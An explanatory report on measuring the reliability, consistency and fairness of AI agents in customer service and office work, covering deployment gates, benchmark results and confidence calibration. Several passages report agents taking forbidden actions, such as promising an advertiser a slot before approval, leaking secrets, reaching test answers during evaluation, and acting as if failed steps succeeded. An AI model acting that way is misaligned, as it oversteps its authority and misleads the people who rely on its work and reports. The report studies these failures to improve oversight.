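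ServiceNow uses the same name for a much weaker feature. Its *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a daily check for faulty triggers that waste money by repeatedly starting an agent on the same records. By default, the check looks for at least 25 records that have each set off the agent more than five times in a day, and it only sends warning emails. If the customer turns on enforcement, it disables the trigger on the third consecutive day.

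Control towers therefore help most after a person or an automatic check has recognised that an agent is misbehaving. They make it easier to take away its freedom, which any scheme of earned freedom needs. Deciding whether an agent deserves more freedom requires evidence about its individual decisions.

### What a high resolution rate leaves out

OpenAI's 75% is the most prominent figure offered for this approach, but it isn't evidence of that kind, because an issue can end without a person even when the agent got it wrong. For example, a caller may accept a mistaken refusal, or give up and not call again. OpenAI doesn't define "resolved" or publish an error rate.

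An average can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the agent resolves 85% of issues for the three-quarters of callers who describe their problems clearly, but only 45% for the quarter who struggle to. The overall rate is still 75%. OpenAI gives no breakdown by type of caller, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its service has such a gap.

The fall in escalations is just as ambiguous. The agent may have learned to solve more problems, or it may have started keeping cases it should have passed on. Escalation is one of the main safeguards in Presence, so a company that rewards its team for reducing escalations may weaken the safeguard without noticing.

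OpenAI replies that within weeks the agent met or exceeded the company's benchmarks for the quality of human support. Human staff also make mistakes and treat similar callers differently, so they are a fairer standard than perfection. But OpenAI doesn't publish the benchmarks or the scores, so the claim is hard to assess.

A better reply is that the design lets a company find out for itself. Presence can keep records of sessions and actions. Reviewers could judge a random sample of resolved cases, some handled by agents and some by people, without knowing which were which. They could also compare error rates across groups of customers, and use simulations to present the same problem with different names, accents or ways of speaking. The company could then base an agent's freedom on those results rather than on the resolution rate.

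This defence of the approach seems convincing, but it depends on companies doing the checks. A business that sees fewer calls reaching its staff has an obvious reason to expand the agent's job, and a weaker one to pay people to re-examine cases that appear closed. OpenAI and Salesforce also don't specify an error rate at which an agent should gain or lose freedom, so each customer has to choose its own.

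## The case for proof of reliability before deployment

Supporters of proof before deployment think a system's performance in tests matters more than whether it is a workflow or an agent. Robodebt applied a wrong rule uniformly, and tests using casual workers' real fortnightly pay would have exposed the error. An agent that varies between runs may still be right more often than the process it replaces. They argue that both kinds of system should have to pass the same tests before they act alone.

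Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University state this view most clearly. They want companies to require minimum scores from agents, much as aviation requires certification before an aircraft system enters service. Unlike Trefler, OpenAI and Salesforce, they have no agents or workflow software to sell, although OpenAI and Google gave them free computing for their experiments. One of their more speculative ideas is close to Trefler's design: an agent that tries different strategies during development, then follows a consistent plan once deployed instead of improvising.

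### Four dimensions of reliability

The Princeton team looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries where failures can kill. It found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures.

In aviation, flight-critical software must give the same output every time under the same conditions. The team gives the business example of an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. If five customers had each sent that request, two would have been refused refunds by chance.

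A robust system keeps working when conditions change. Carmakers test how a car responds to a failed sensor or bad weather. An agent should likewise cope when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a flight database starts showing departure times as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. It should also cope when a tool fails. If an order lookup times out, a robust agent tries again, while a fragile one may tell the customer that the order doesn't exist.

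Predictability means knowing when a system is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures and estimate the probability of each. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for AI agents, so Rabanser and colleagues test whether an agent's own confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. An AI agent that processes insurance claims should report its doubt and pass the claim to a person when it can't tell whether a receipt is genuine.

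Severity is how much damage a failure does. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but accepts minor faults far more often. Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary agents that manage a company's files and have the same accuracy score, since each completes 80% of its tasks. One puts a document in the wrong folder when it fails, while the other sometimes deletes documents permanently.

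The team also counts rule violations that happen to do no harm. For example, an airline's agent might change a booking without checking the caller's identity because the caller gave a booking reference. Even if the caller is the real passenger, a fraudster who guessed a reference could use the same gap. The team reports severity separately from its overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

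### When an agent's confidence is useful

Two properties determine whether a company can use an agent's confidence to decide which cases people should check. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence in each of 100 decisions, about 80 should be correct. Discrimination is the agent's ability to be more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong.

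Suppose two agents each decide 1,000 refund cases and get 900 right. Agent A reports 90% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 100 mistakes. Agent B reports 99% confidence in 800 cases, of which 792 are right, and 54% in the other 200, of which 108 are right. Agent B is just as well calibrated, and it also discriminates, because 92 of its 100 mistakes are in the low-confidence cases.

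| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Cases the company sends to staff | 200 chosen at random | The 200 with 54% confidence |
| Errors left among the other 800 | About 80 | 8 |

An agent can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. If Agent B reported 99% and 95% instead, the company could still send the less confident group to staff. But a rule that escalated cases below 90% confidence would escalate none of them, and the company might not notice for months. In the Princeton tests, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination improved on only one of the two sets of tasks.

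### Why 90% can be enough for an assistant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A programmer who gets ten suggestions from a coding assistant can easily discard the bad one. But if an unattended refund agent gets one decision in ten wrong, its mistakes directly affect customers.

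The company could ask people to approve every decision, but at one minute each, a fleet making 500,000 decisions a day would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Those reviewers would also have to stay attentive. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft standard whose lead author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks, cite long-standing research showing that people who supervise a competent machine become slow and start approving by reflex. Hsu and colleagues would therefore judge an agent's autonomy partly from the approval log. If reviewers almost never edit or reject anything, the bank should treat the agent as one that handles whole tasks itself, whatever the official procedure requires. A bank can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting wrong proposals, which software blocks before they do any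 harm, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Many companies have kept their agents under close human supervision. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. The practitioners named reliability as their main difficulty.

### A deployment gate for a refund agent

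The Princeton team recommends that companies test agents repeatedly and under varied conditions, require minimum scores before an agent moves from a pilot to real work, report and study incidents, and hold agents that act with less supervision to higher standards. The table applies these recommendations to the shop's refund agent from earlier sections. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the shop measures | Staff approve every refund | Agent pays up to $50 alone |
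|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, leaving out escalated cases | At least 90% | At least 99.5% |
| Cases with the same decision in all five runs | No minimum | At least 97% |
| Correct decisions when testers reword requests or make tools fail | At least 85% | At least 99% |
| Gap between stated confidence and actual success | No limit | At most 2 percentage points |
| Would-be errors that the agent escalates | No minimum | At least 80% |
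| Cases that the agent escalates | No limit | At most 20% |
| Attempts to pay the wrong person or exceed the limit | None | None |

The shop collects 1,000 past cases and has experienced staff agree on the right answer to each. It then runs the agent five times on every case, in a copy of its systems that moves no money. An agent that would get only 98% of cases right if it decided them all could still pass by escalating the doubtful ones. If it escalated 200 cases, and those included 16 of the 20 it would have got wrong, it would make four errors in the 800 it decided, or 0.5%.

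Now suppose that the agent decides 99.7% of cases correctly but sends money to another customer's card in two of the 5,000 runs. It fails despite its high average. At 500,000 refunds a day, that error rate would mean 200 payments a day to the wrong card. Hsu and colleagues use the same principle for banks. They call these minimum requirements floors, and failing one blocks approval however good the average is. For an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime, one floor is that it never invents a fact in its written account of a case.

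Simpler gates can let dangerous agents through. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes one that approves an agent if it passes at least 95% of simulated tests, requires a person's approval between 80% and 95%, and blocks it below 80%. If the tests resembled ordinary work, a fleet of this size could pass automatically and still make 25,000 errors a day.

Even the stricter gate can't prove that serious failures are rare enough. If the agent made no serious error in 1,000 different cases, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 1,500 serious errors a day across the fleet. Running each case five times helps measure consistency, but it still tests only 1,000 different cases. To show that the rate is probably below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 cases without a serious error. A large fleet could handle that many in less than a day if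 the agent only proposed decisions while the existing process made them. Software could check automatically whether each proposed payment matched the original card, but people would need far longer to judge whether each refusal was fair.

The evidence also goes out of date. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this definition doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody can specify every request an agent will receive and its surroundings keep changing. Their scores are therefore weaker evidence than an aircraft part's certificate. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to NIST, the US standards agency, recommends regular retesting because a newer model is not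 always more reliable. In Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, approval expires after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

Incidents show what the tests missed. The Princeton advice points to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects anonymous, structured reports. If a shop's agent paid a customer twice after a payment tool timed out, the shop could record a robustness failure and add a test for it. If companies shared such reports, others could add the same test before making the same mistake.

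### Passing the test without being reliable

One objection is that companies will improve the scores without improving the agent. An agent that refuses every refund is perfectly consistent, and one that escalates every case makes no wrong decisions, which is why the table limits escalation. Developers can also tune an agent to handle the known test cases and little else. Rabanser and colleagues themselves warn that good scores could create a false sense of security and give companies an excuse to deploy too early.

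Tests can also go wrong when nobody intends to cheat. The Princeton team audited its own experiments and found that agents could access the answers to GAIA, a set of research tasks for general assistants. One file available to the agents contained the answers, and in many cases an agent went straight to an online copy of the test. Outside readers also found a mistake in the team's formula for consistency. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes these problems and the corrections. A company's private tests would rarely get as much outside scrutiny.

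An agent that passes a company's own tests may still fail after deployment. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members. Among those whose organisations test before deployment, 61% had seen an agent or other language-model feature pass and then cause a failure that affected customers within the previous year. The respondents chose to take part, and the figure doesn't show how many features passed and worked well, so it can't establish how often features that pass tests later fail. It does suggest that companies should keep supervising agents after they pass.

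Supporters reply that better tests are harder to game. Hsu and colleagues propose an optional benchmark in which an independent assessor uses hidden cases that change over time. Using several measures also helps, because an agent that refuses everything will do badly on accuracy. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses twelve criteria to decide whether its cars are ready. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company as saying that no single metric can evaluate safety. Rabanser and colleagues add that passing should be necessary but not sufficient, and that human oversight and monitoring are also needed.

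These replies are good, but they depend heavily on who runs the tests. A company that writes the test cases, sets the thresholds and profits from a pass has a strong incentive to be lenient. Independent assessors would help, though Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled who would qualify.

### The cost of waiting

The other objection is that while an agent is kept out, people continue to do the work, and they make mistakes too. Suppose a company's staff get 2% of decisions wrong and its agent would get 1% wrong. The agent fails the 99.5% threshold, but if the company makes 500,000 decisions a day, each day of waiting means 5,000 extra errors. The wait could be long, because Rabanser and colleagues expect the step from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They note that people typically score just over 90% on GAIA, so requiring 99.9% may hold agents to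 a far higher standard than companies have ever set for staff.

Supporters can answer that an agent that fails the gate can still propose decisions for staff to approve, which helps customers sooner and produces more evidence. A faulty update may also make the agents all err at once, which is less likely with clerks. The Princeton team asks for 99.9% or more only where the stakes are high, and they are not high for a $50 refund.

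The objection still seems right about fixed thresholds that ignore the existing process. A company should test its staff and the agent on the same cases and compare the results. If the agent makes fewer errors than staff for every main group of customers and meets the minimum standards on serious harm, it is hard to justify rejecting it for missing some other fixed threshold. Waymo's standard also accepts some risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) treats readiness as a judgement about the risk that remains in each new deployment.

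A threshold based on human performance brings this position closer to that of companies that give agents more freedom as their record improves. The main difference is that under this position, a company must commit to a number before it sees the results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away when the agent is already saving money.

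## Do more capable agents behave more consistently?

The evidence suggests that models that solve more tasks usually also repeat their successes more dependably, though some kinds of mistake decline much more slowly than others. This matters to a company whose agent fails a reliability test. The company could wait for a new model, since one arrives every few months and usually solves more tasks than the last, but waiting will work only if the new model is also more consistent.

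### How the Princeton team measured 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked on 165 GAIA tasks, which often require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code, and on 26 tasks from the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service simulation.

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an outside audit found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys, and the Princeton team dropped those. The models then looked more accurate and better calibrated, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. They didn't reliably look more consistent.

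Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team also reran the tasks with one kind of change at a time. In one condition, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions the way hurried people type, with abbreviations and typos. In another, 20% of tool calls hit a fault such as a timeout. In a third, the team changed the names and formats of the data. The robustness score for each change is the agent's accuracy with the change divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1.

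To score the consistency of results, the team takes p, the share of runs in which the agent solves a task, and calculates

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent that solves a task in four of five runs has p = 0.8, so its score on that task is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. The chance that two runs of the same task end the same way is (1 + score) / 2.

| Success rate on a task (p) | Outcome consistency | Chance that two runs agree |
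|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 68% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 82% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 98% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

The formula treats success and failure alike, so an agent that solves a task one time in ten gets the same 0.64 as one that solves it nine times in ten.

Two features of the experiment probably make the agents look more consistent than they are. With only five runs, an agent whose true success rate is 50% will sometimes succeed or fail every time by luck, and its average consistency score is 0.2 instead of 0. The team also set the temperature to zero for the models that allow it, and acknowledges that a company using a higher temperature to get better answers may see less reliable behaviour.

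### What improved in two years

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. The team's overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Compliance with rules improved along with calibration. GPT-4o checked the records of the τ-bench runs for violations such as unauthorised changes, wrong amounts and skipped identity checks. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. For all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Even the most compliant agent on the Princeton tracker broke a rule in about 1% of tasks, although most violations in the study were of low or moderate severity.

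On τ-bench's customer-service cases, most models' confidence was still no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. With most of these models, a company would have caught about as many errors by escalating cases at random as by escalating the least confident ones.

Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but several were much less accurate on GAIA when the instructions were reworded. The fault test was fairly mild, though. In the team's published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, so only about one call in 50 ends in an error the agent has to handle.

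Rabanser and colleagues report that consistency improved little as agents became more capable. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to do a task.

Another possible explanation, suggested by the tracker's scores, is that some small models look consistent because they consistently fail. The least accurate agent solves only 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. The four most accurate agents, which solve 75% to 80% of tasks, score between 0.81 and 0.87, and the other ten score between 0.55 and 0.73. Among agents that solve at least half of the tasks, the more accurate ones are generally more consistent. But even at a score of 0.87,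 two runs of the same task end differently about one time in 15.

### Newer models on business tasks

Several studies have since tested newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings, car insurance claims and employees' requests for IT help. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and software then checked the records for wrong, missing or extra changes.

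Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5% of tasks on an average run and 47.5% in all 20 runs, so it must get a large group of tasks right nearly every time. Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), averaged 57.4% but solved only 17.6% in all 20 runs. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once and 10.9% every time.

Models with similar average success rates can differ greatly in consistency. The Princeton score can be approximated from the standard errors that Li and colleagues report, because a consistent model solves most tasks either nearly always or hardly ever, which widens the spread of its scores across tasks. By this calculation, Claude Opus 5 scores about 0.85 and GPT-5.4 about 0.63, though their average success rates are almost the same. GPT-6 Astra, a later model than GPT-5.4, solved fewer tasks on average (58.3% against 65.4%) but was far more consistent,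 at about 0.86. Its maker seems to have improved consistency separately from success on these tasks.

On average across the models, about 80% of failed runs failed mainly because the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet condition. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. The Princeton agents handled faults much better, but most of the faults they faced went away when the software tried again, whereas an agent that has looked up the wrong order has to work out what it did wrong.

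A similar contrast between models appears in programming. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A company that gets only one attempt per customer might therefore prefer GPT-6 Astra.

The same study shows how an average can hide inconsistency. When the testers repeated the whole benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest total score of any model, yet its results on individual tasks varied the most, because the differences cancelled out in the total. Similarly, a fleet could approve the same share of refunds every week and still treat similar requests differently.

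Consistency depends on the model as well as the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gave several agents the same 50 tasks repeatedly and found that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for one agent to 46% for another. Agents can also repeat the same mistake. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents failed to solve even one task of a certain type on all three attempts, and their failures recurred when they tried again.

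### A hundred simulated workdays

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these tests and the closest to ordinary office work. It gave each agent a job for a day in a small simulated organisation, where the agent used email, chat, a calendar and files. A language model played the agent's colleagues, who had their own goals and authority. The 100 workdays cover 60 occupations. The tasks are easy, such as updating a schedule, but the agent must also work out whose approval it needs and what it may tell whom. The agent passes a day only if it passes every check on its conduct.

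Barres and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 20 configurations. Each configuration did every workday three times. GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort did best, solving 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times. The table compares it with five other models at their highest tested effort. The last column shows the share of tasks solved at least once that were solved all three times.

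| Model | Average run | At least once in three | All three times | Share of solved tasks that it solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% | 34% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 30% |

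Stronger models generally repeat their successes more often than weaker ones, but there are exceptions. GPT-6.2 Astra solves many more tasks than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but does not repeat a larger share of them. With 100 tasks and three runs, some of these gaps could be due to chance, and the top seven configurations are too close to rank by tasks solved every time. Agreement between runs is a poor measure by itself because it also counts repeated failures. Two runs of Kimi K3.1 ended the same way 87% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but mostly because both runs failed.

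The result also appeared outside the researchers' own software. Devin, a commercial agent from Cognition, did the same workdays using Claude Opus 5.5. It solved 63.6% of them at least once and 11.1% every time.

In one task, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show along with an advertiser's slot. GPT-6.2 Astra handled this perfectly in one of three runs. In the other two, it rebuilt the schedule and told the right people, but it also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the customer had already seen it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 32 tasks in some runs but not others, and in half of those tasks, it took a forbidden action in at least one failed run. Such failures are worse than unfinished work because retrying the task doesn't undo a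 promise already made to a customer.

### Mistakes that capability does less to remove

Barres and colleagues sorted their 566 checks by type of difficulty. On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which an agent can satisfy alone with the information it has, and 69.7% of the organisational checks, which depend on the agent's relationship to other people. Among the organisational checks, they passed only 61.3% of those that required discretion and fairness, such as keeping a colleague's secret. The most common failure of discretion was revealing a secret through the wording of a refusal. For example, an agent might answer a question about a planned redundancy by saying that it can't discuss staff departures yet.

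When nine of the models used more reasoning, their failures to do something required fell by 30%, but their forbidden actions fell by only 10%. For a refund agent, this would mean that more reasoning reduces forgotten valid refunds more than it reduces promises of refunds the agent isn't allowed to give.

General capability had a similarly uneven effect. Barres and colleagues compared the results of 15 models with an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. The index correlated strongly with performance on most checks (0.87, where 1 would be perfect) but only weakly with how well a model kept information confidential (0.30). The three strongest configurations failed 8.3% of the non-confidentiality checks, compared with 28.2% for the three weakest, a reduction of about 70%. On the confidentiality checks, the strongest failed 31.4% and the weakest 48.2%, a reduction of only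 about 35%. The confidentiality figures rest on just 36 checks, and human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader less often on these than on others.

People also found discretion hard. The researchers had 54 professionals do the simulated workdays, some with an AI assistant and some without, and graded them on 27 of the tasks using the same checks as for the agents. The average agent scored 26 percentage points higher than the people on technical checks and 21 points higher on organisational checks other than discretion. Its one-point lead on discretion could easily be chance. The comparison favours the agents, because the people were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed. With time to read the files, they might well have beaten the average agent on discretion.

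Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. This excluded the easiest days, so the 50.0% does not estimate how often an agent would handle a normal office day correctly. The benchmark is better evidence of which kinds of mistakes strong models still make and how much their behavior varies from run to run.

### How fast rare failures shrink

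Accuracy alone won't show whether an agent's failures are predictable, so reliability needs to be measured separately for as long as agents make mistakes. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that this is unnecessary because a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that is always right is always consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence, just as a classifier that makes no errors can't make more errors about one group of people than another. But they say today's models are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder tests as models improve.

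An agent with near-perfect accuracy must also have near-perfect outcome consistency. If its average success rate is a, its consistency score can't be lower than (2a − 1)², because differences in difficulty between tasks can only raise the score. The minimum is 0.36 at 80% success, 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%.

The reply about harder tests is weaker from a company's point of view. Researchers replace a test once models master it, but a shop's returns policy doesn't get harder every year. An agent could become almost perfect at refunds while still struggling with the latest benchmark. The objection may eventually prove right for a narrow job that stays the same, and the company cares about how soon that happens.

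Work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, allows a rough estimate of consistency. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. For GPT-5, released in 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortened the tasks by more than four fifths. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest.

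METR can no longer measure the best models this precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 some of its hardest software tasks and could not find the limit of the model's ability, although the model still occasionally misread subtle instructions. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models were becoming harder to measure.

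METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have followed very similar trends.

If that is right, one can estimate how quickly errors should fall on a task that stays the same. METR fits a logistic curve to its results. On such a curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on a task of length t are

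odds = (H / t)^b

where H is the 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons give a b of about 0.8. Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, and about four doublings cut a low error rate to a tenth. On this curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as many doublings as going from 90% to 99%.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra, so a tenfold fall in errors would take a little over two years. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. At the faster pace between those two models, a tenfold fall would take about eight months, though the estimate of the newer model's horizon is very uncertain. A fleet that gets 1% of its 500,000 daily decisions wrong would still make 500 errors a day after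 one tenfold fall and 50 after two.

This calculation extrapolates METR's curve well beyond the success rates it was built to measure, and refunds aren't software tasks. It also assumes that agents fail because the work is too hard for them, which isn't why an agent offers a customer something before the manager has approved it. If leaks and unauthorised promises fall as slowly with capability as they did in CoworkerBench, they will make up a growing share of the remaining errors, and removing them through better models alone may take much longer.

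The consistency score also becomes less useful at very high accuracy. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time scores 1 if its errors always fall on the same 0.1% of cases, and 0.996 if they occur at random. These scores are almost identical, but the company could learn which cases to send to staff only if the errors always fall on the same ones.

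## Are customers in the same situation treated alike?

Trefler imagined two mortgage applicants with similar finances who get opposite answers from a bank's agent. This could happen because the agent decides the same application differently on different days, because it responds to how each applicant wrote, or because it responds to a name, dialect or address that suggests the applicant belongs to a particular group. Recent experiments suggest that names now make little difference to models' decisions, but that chance and wording still change the result for a noticeable share of customers.

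### What an average hides

Suppose three shops each receive 1,000 valid refund requests and pay 800 of them.

| How the shop's agents behave | Refunds paid | Decisions that change on a second run | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay each request with an 80% chance | 800 | 32% | Running the same requests again |
| Always pay 800, and always refuse 200 because of their phrasing | 800 | None | Rewording the requests |
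| Pay 90% of one group of 500 customers and 70% of another | 800 | 30% | Comparing the groups |

The refund rate is 80% in all three shops. In the first, the inequality is random, so a refused customer may well succeed by applying again. In the third, it is systematic, because the same group does worse every day. The second shop, where the outcome depends on wording, falls between the two. It is hard to predict which phrasing will do better, but a customer who resends the same message may get the same refusal.

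### The same case on two days

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had models choose a remedy for real complaints about American financial companies: no action, an action without payment, or money. When GPT-4o-mini, an older model, was given some identical texts again on a later date, at temperature zero, it chose the same remedy 97.2% of the time. At that rate, a fleet that makes 500,000 decisions a day would change about 14,000 of them if it made them again.

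Longer jobs give an agent more chances to diverge. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. On the 25 tasks given as a single instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol fully succeeded in 55% of attempts but succeeded all eight times on only 32% of the tasks. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 38.5% of attempts but did not succeed all eight times on any task.

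In one of these tasks, the bank had to credit a business customer for returned payments and collect its processing fees. Claude Opus 5.5 charged the fees twice in five of its eight attempts, which left the customer $344.20 short. It got everything right in two. In another task, two models divided exactly $40,000 among three partners, as instructed, but in 15 of 16 attempts they gave one partner $165 too much at the expense of the others, an error that checking the total would not have revealed.

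Vague policies add to the variation. Amazon's returns policy requires some items to be unused, but it is unclear whether trying on a pair of shoes counts as use. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests around gaps like this and combined each with ten customer personalities. When they repeated a sample of these cases, two runs of GPT-4.1 chose the same outcome 69.5% of the time, and two runs of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B only 28.6%. Human annotators also disagreed about which outcomes were plausible, so the policy's vagueness probably causes much of the inconsistency.

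The result can also depend on the similar past cases that some systems show an agent to guide its decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an Airbnb guest who wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six runs. It approved none of six when it also saw three similar cases labelled as refusals, and all six when the same cases were labelled as approvals. A fleet that uses its own past decisions this way could therefore repeat one early mistake with many later customers.

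### The same task with different records

Two customers rarely send identical cases. More often, they request the same job with different details, as when two employees order different laptops. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), a ServiceNow study, tested agents on 33 recurring types of office task in the company's platform, each with ten different sets of records. The table shows the results for agents that worked by typing commands, averaged over four models.

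| Type of task | Average success | Success on all ten sets of records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering from a catalogue | 96.1% | 69.4% |
| Creating a record by filling in a form | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| Reading a value from a dashboard chart | 39.1% | 0% |

The agents also scored zero in every other category that required reading or computing a displayed value. Models with similar average success rates could differ greatly in consistency. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 77.0% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 73.3%, but GPT-5.4 succeeded on all ten sets of records for 45.5% of task types, compared with 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

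The ten-record figures come from one run of each case, so they can't show whether an agent got a record wrong by chance or would get it wrong every time.

### The same request in different words

Priest's main experiment changed only the writing style of complaints. Two models rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles suggesting writers of different ages, education, social class and home areas, and were told to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. With GPT-5-mini, 22.9% of complaints would have won money in some styles but not others. Rewording also lowered several agents' accuracy in the Princeton tests.

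A third system, Jev, gives each remedy a probability, which allows a finer comparison. Scoring the same text twice moved an average of 2.1% of the probability between remedies. Reversing the order in which the remedies were listed moved 5.8%. Paraphrasing the text moved 9.1% when the social style stayed the same and 9.2% when it changed, so the exact words mattered far more than the kind of person they suggested.

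Some of the rewrites may have changed facts by accident. Two other models checked a sample and flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the versions. But GPT-4o-mini's decisions still disagreed almost as often among the versions that passed.

The styles also had a small systematic effect. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 0.47 percentage points more often to complaints in a college-educated style than to the same complaints in a high-school style. If the fleet had the same gap and half of its 500,000 daily customers wrote in each style, those writing in the high-school style would receive about 1,200 fewer payments a day.

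Priest tested rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before the model decided. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%, but individual decisions did not become clearly more stable, perhaps because the rewrite is another wording. With Jev, the rewriting reversed the age and education gaps. A company that narrows the gaps between groups therefore can't assume it has also made individual decisions more stable.

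### A different name or neighbourhood

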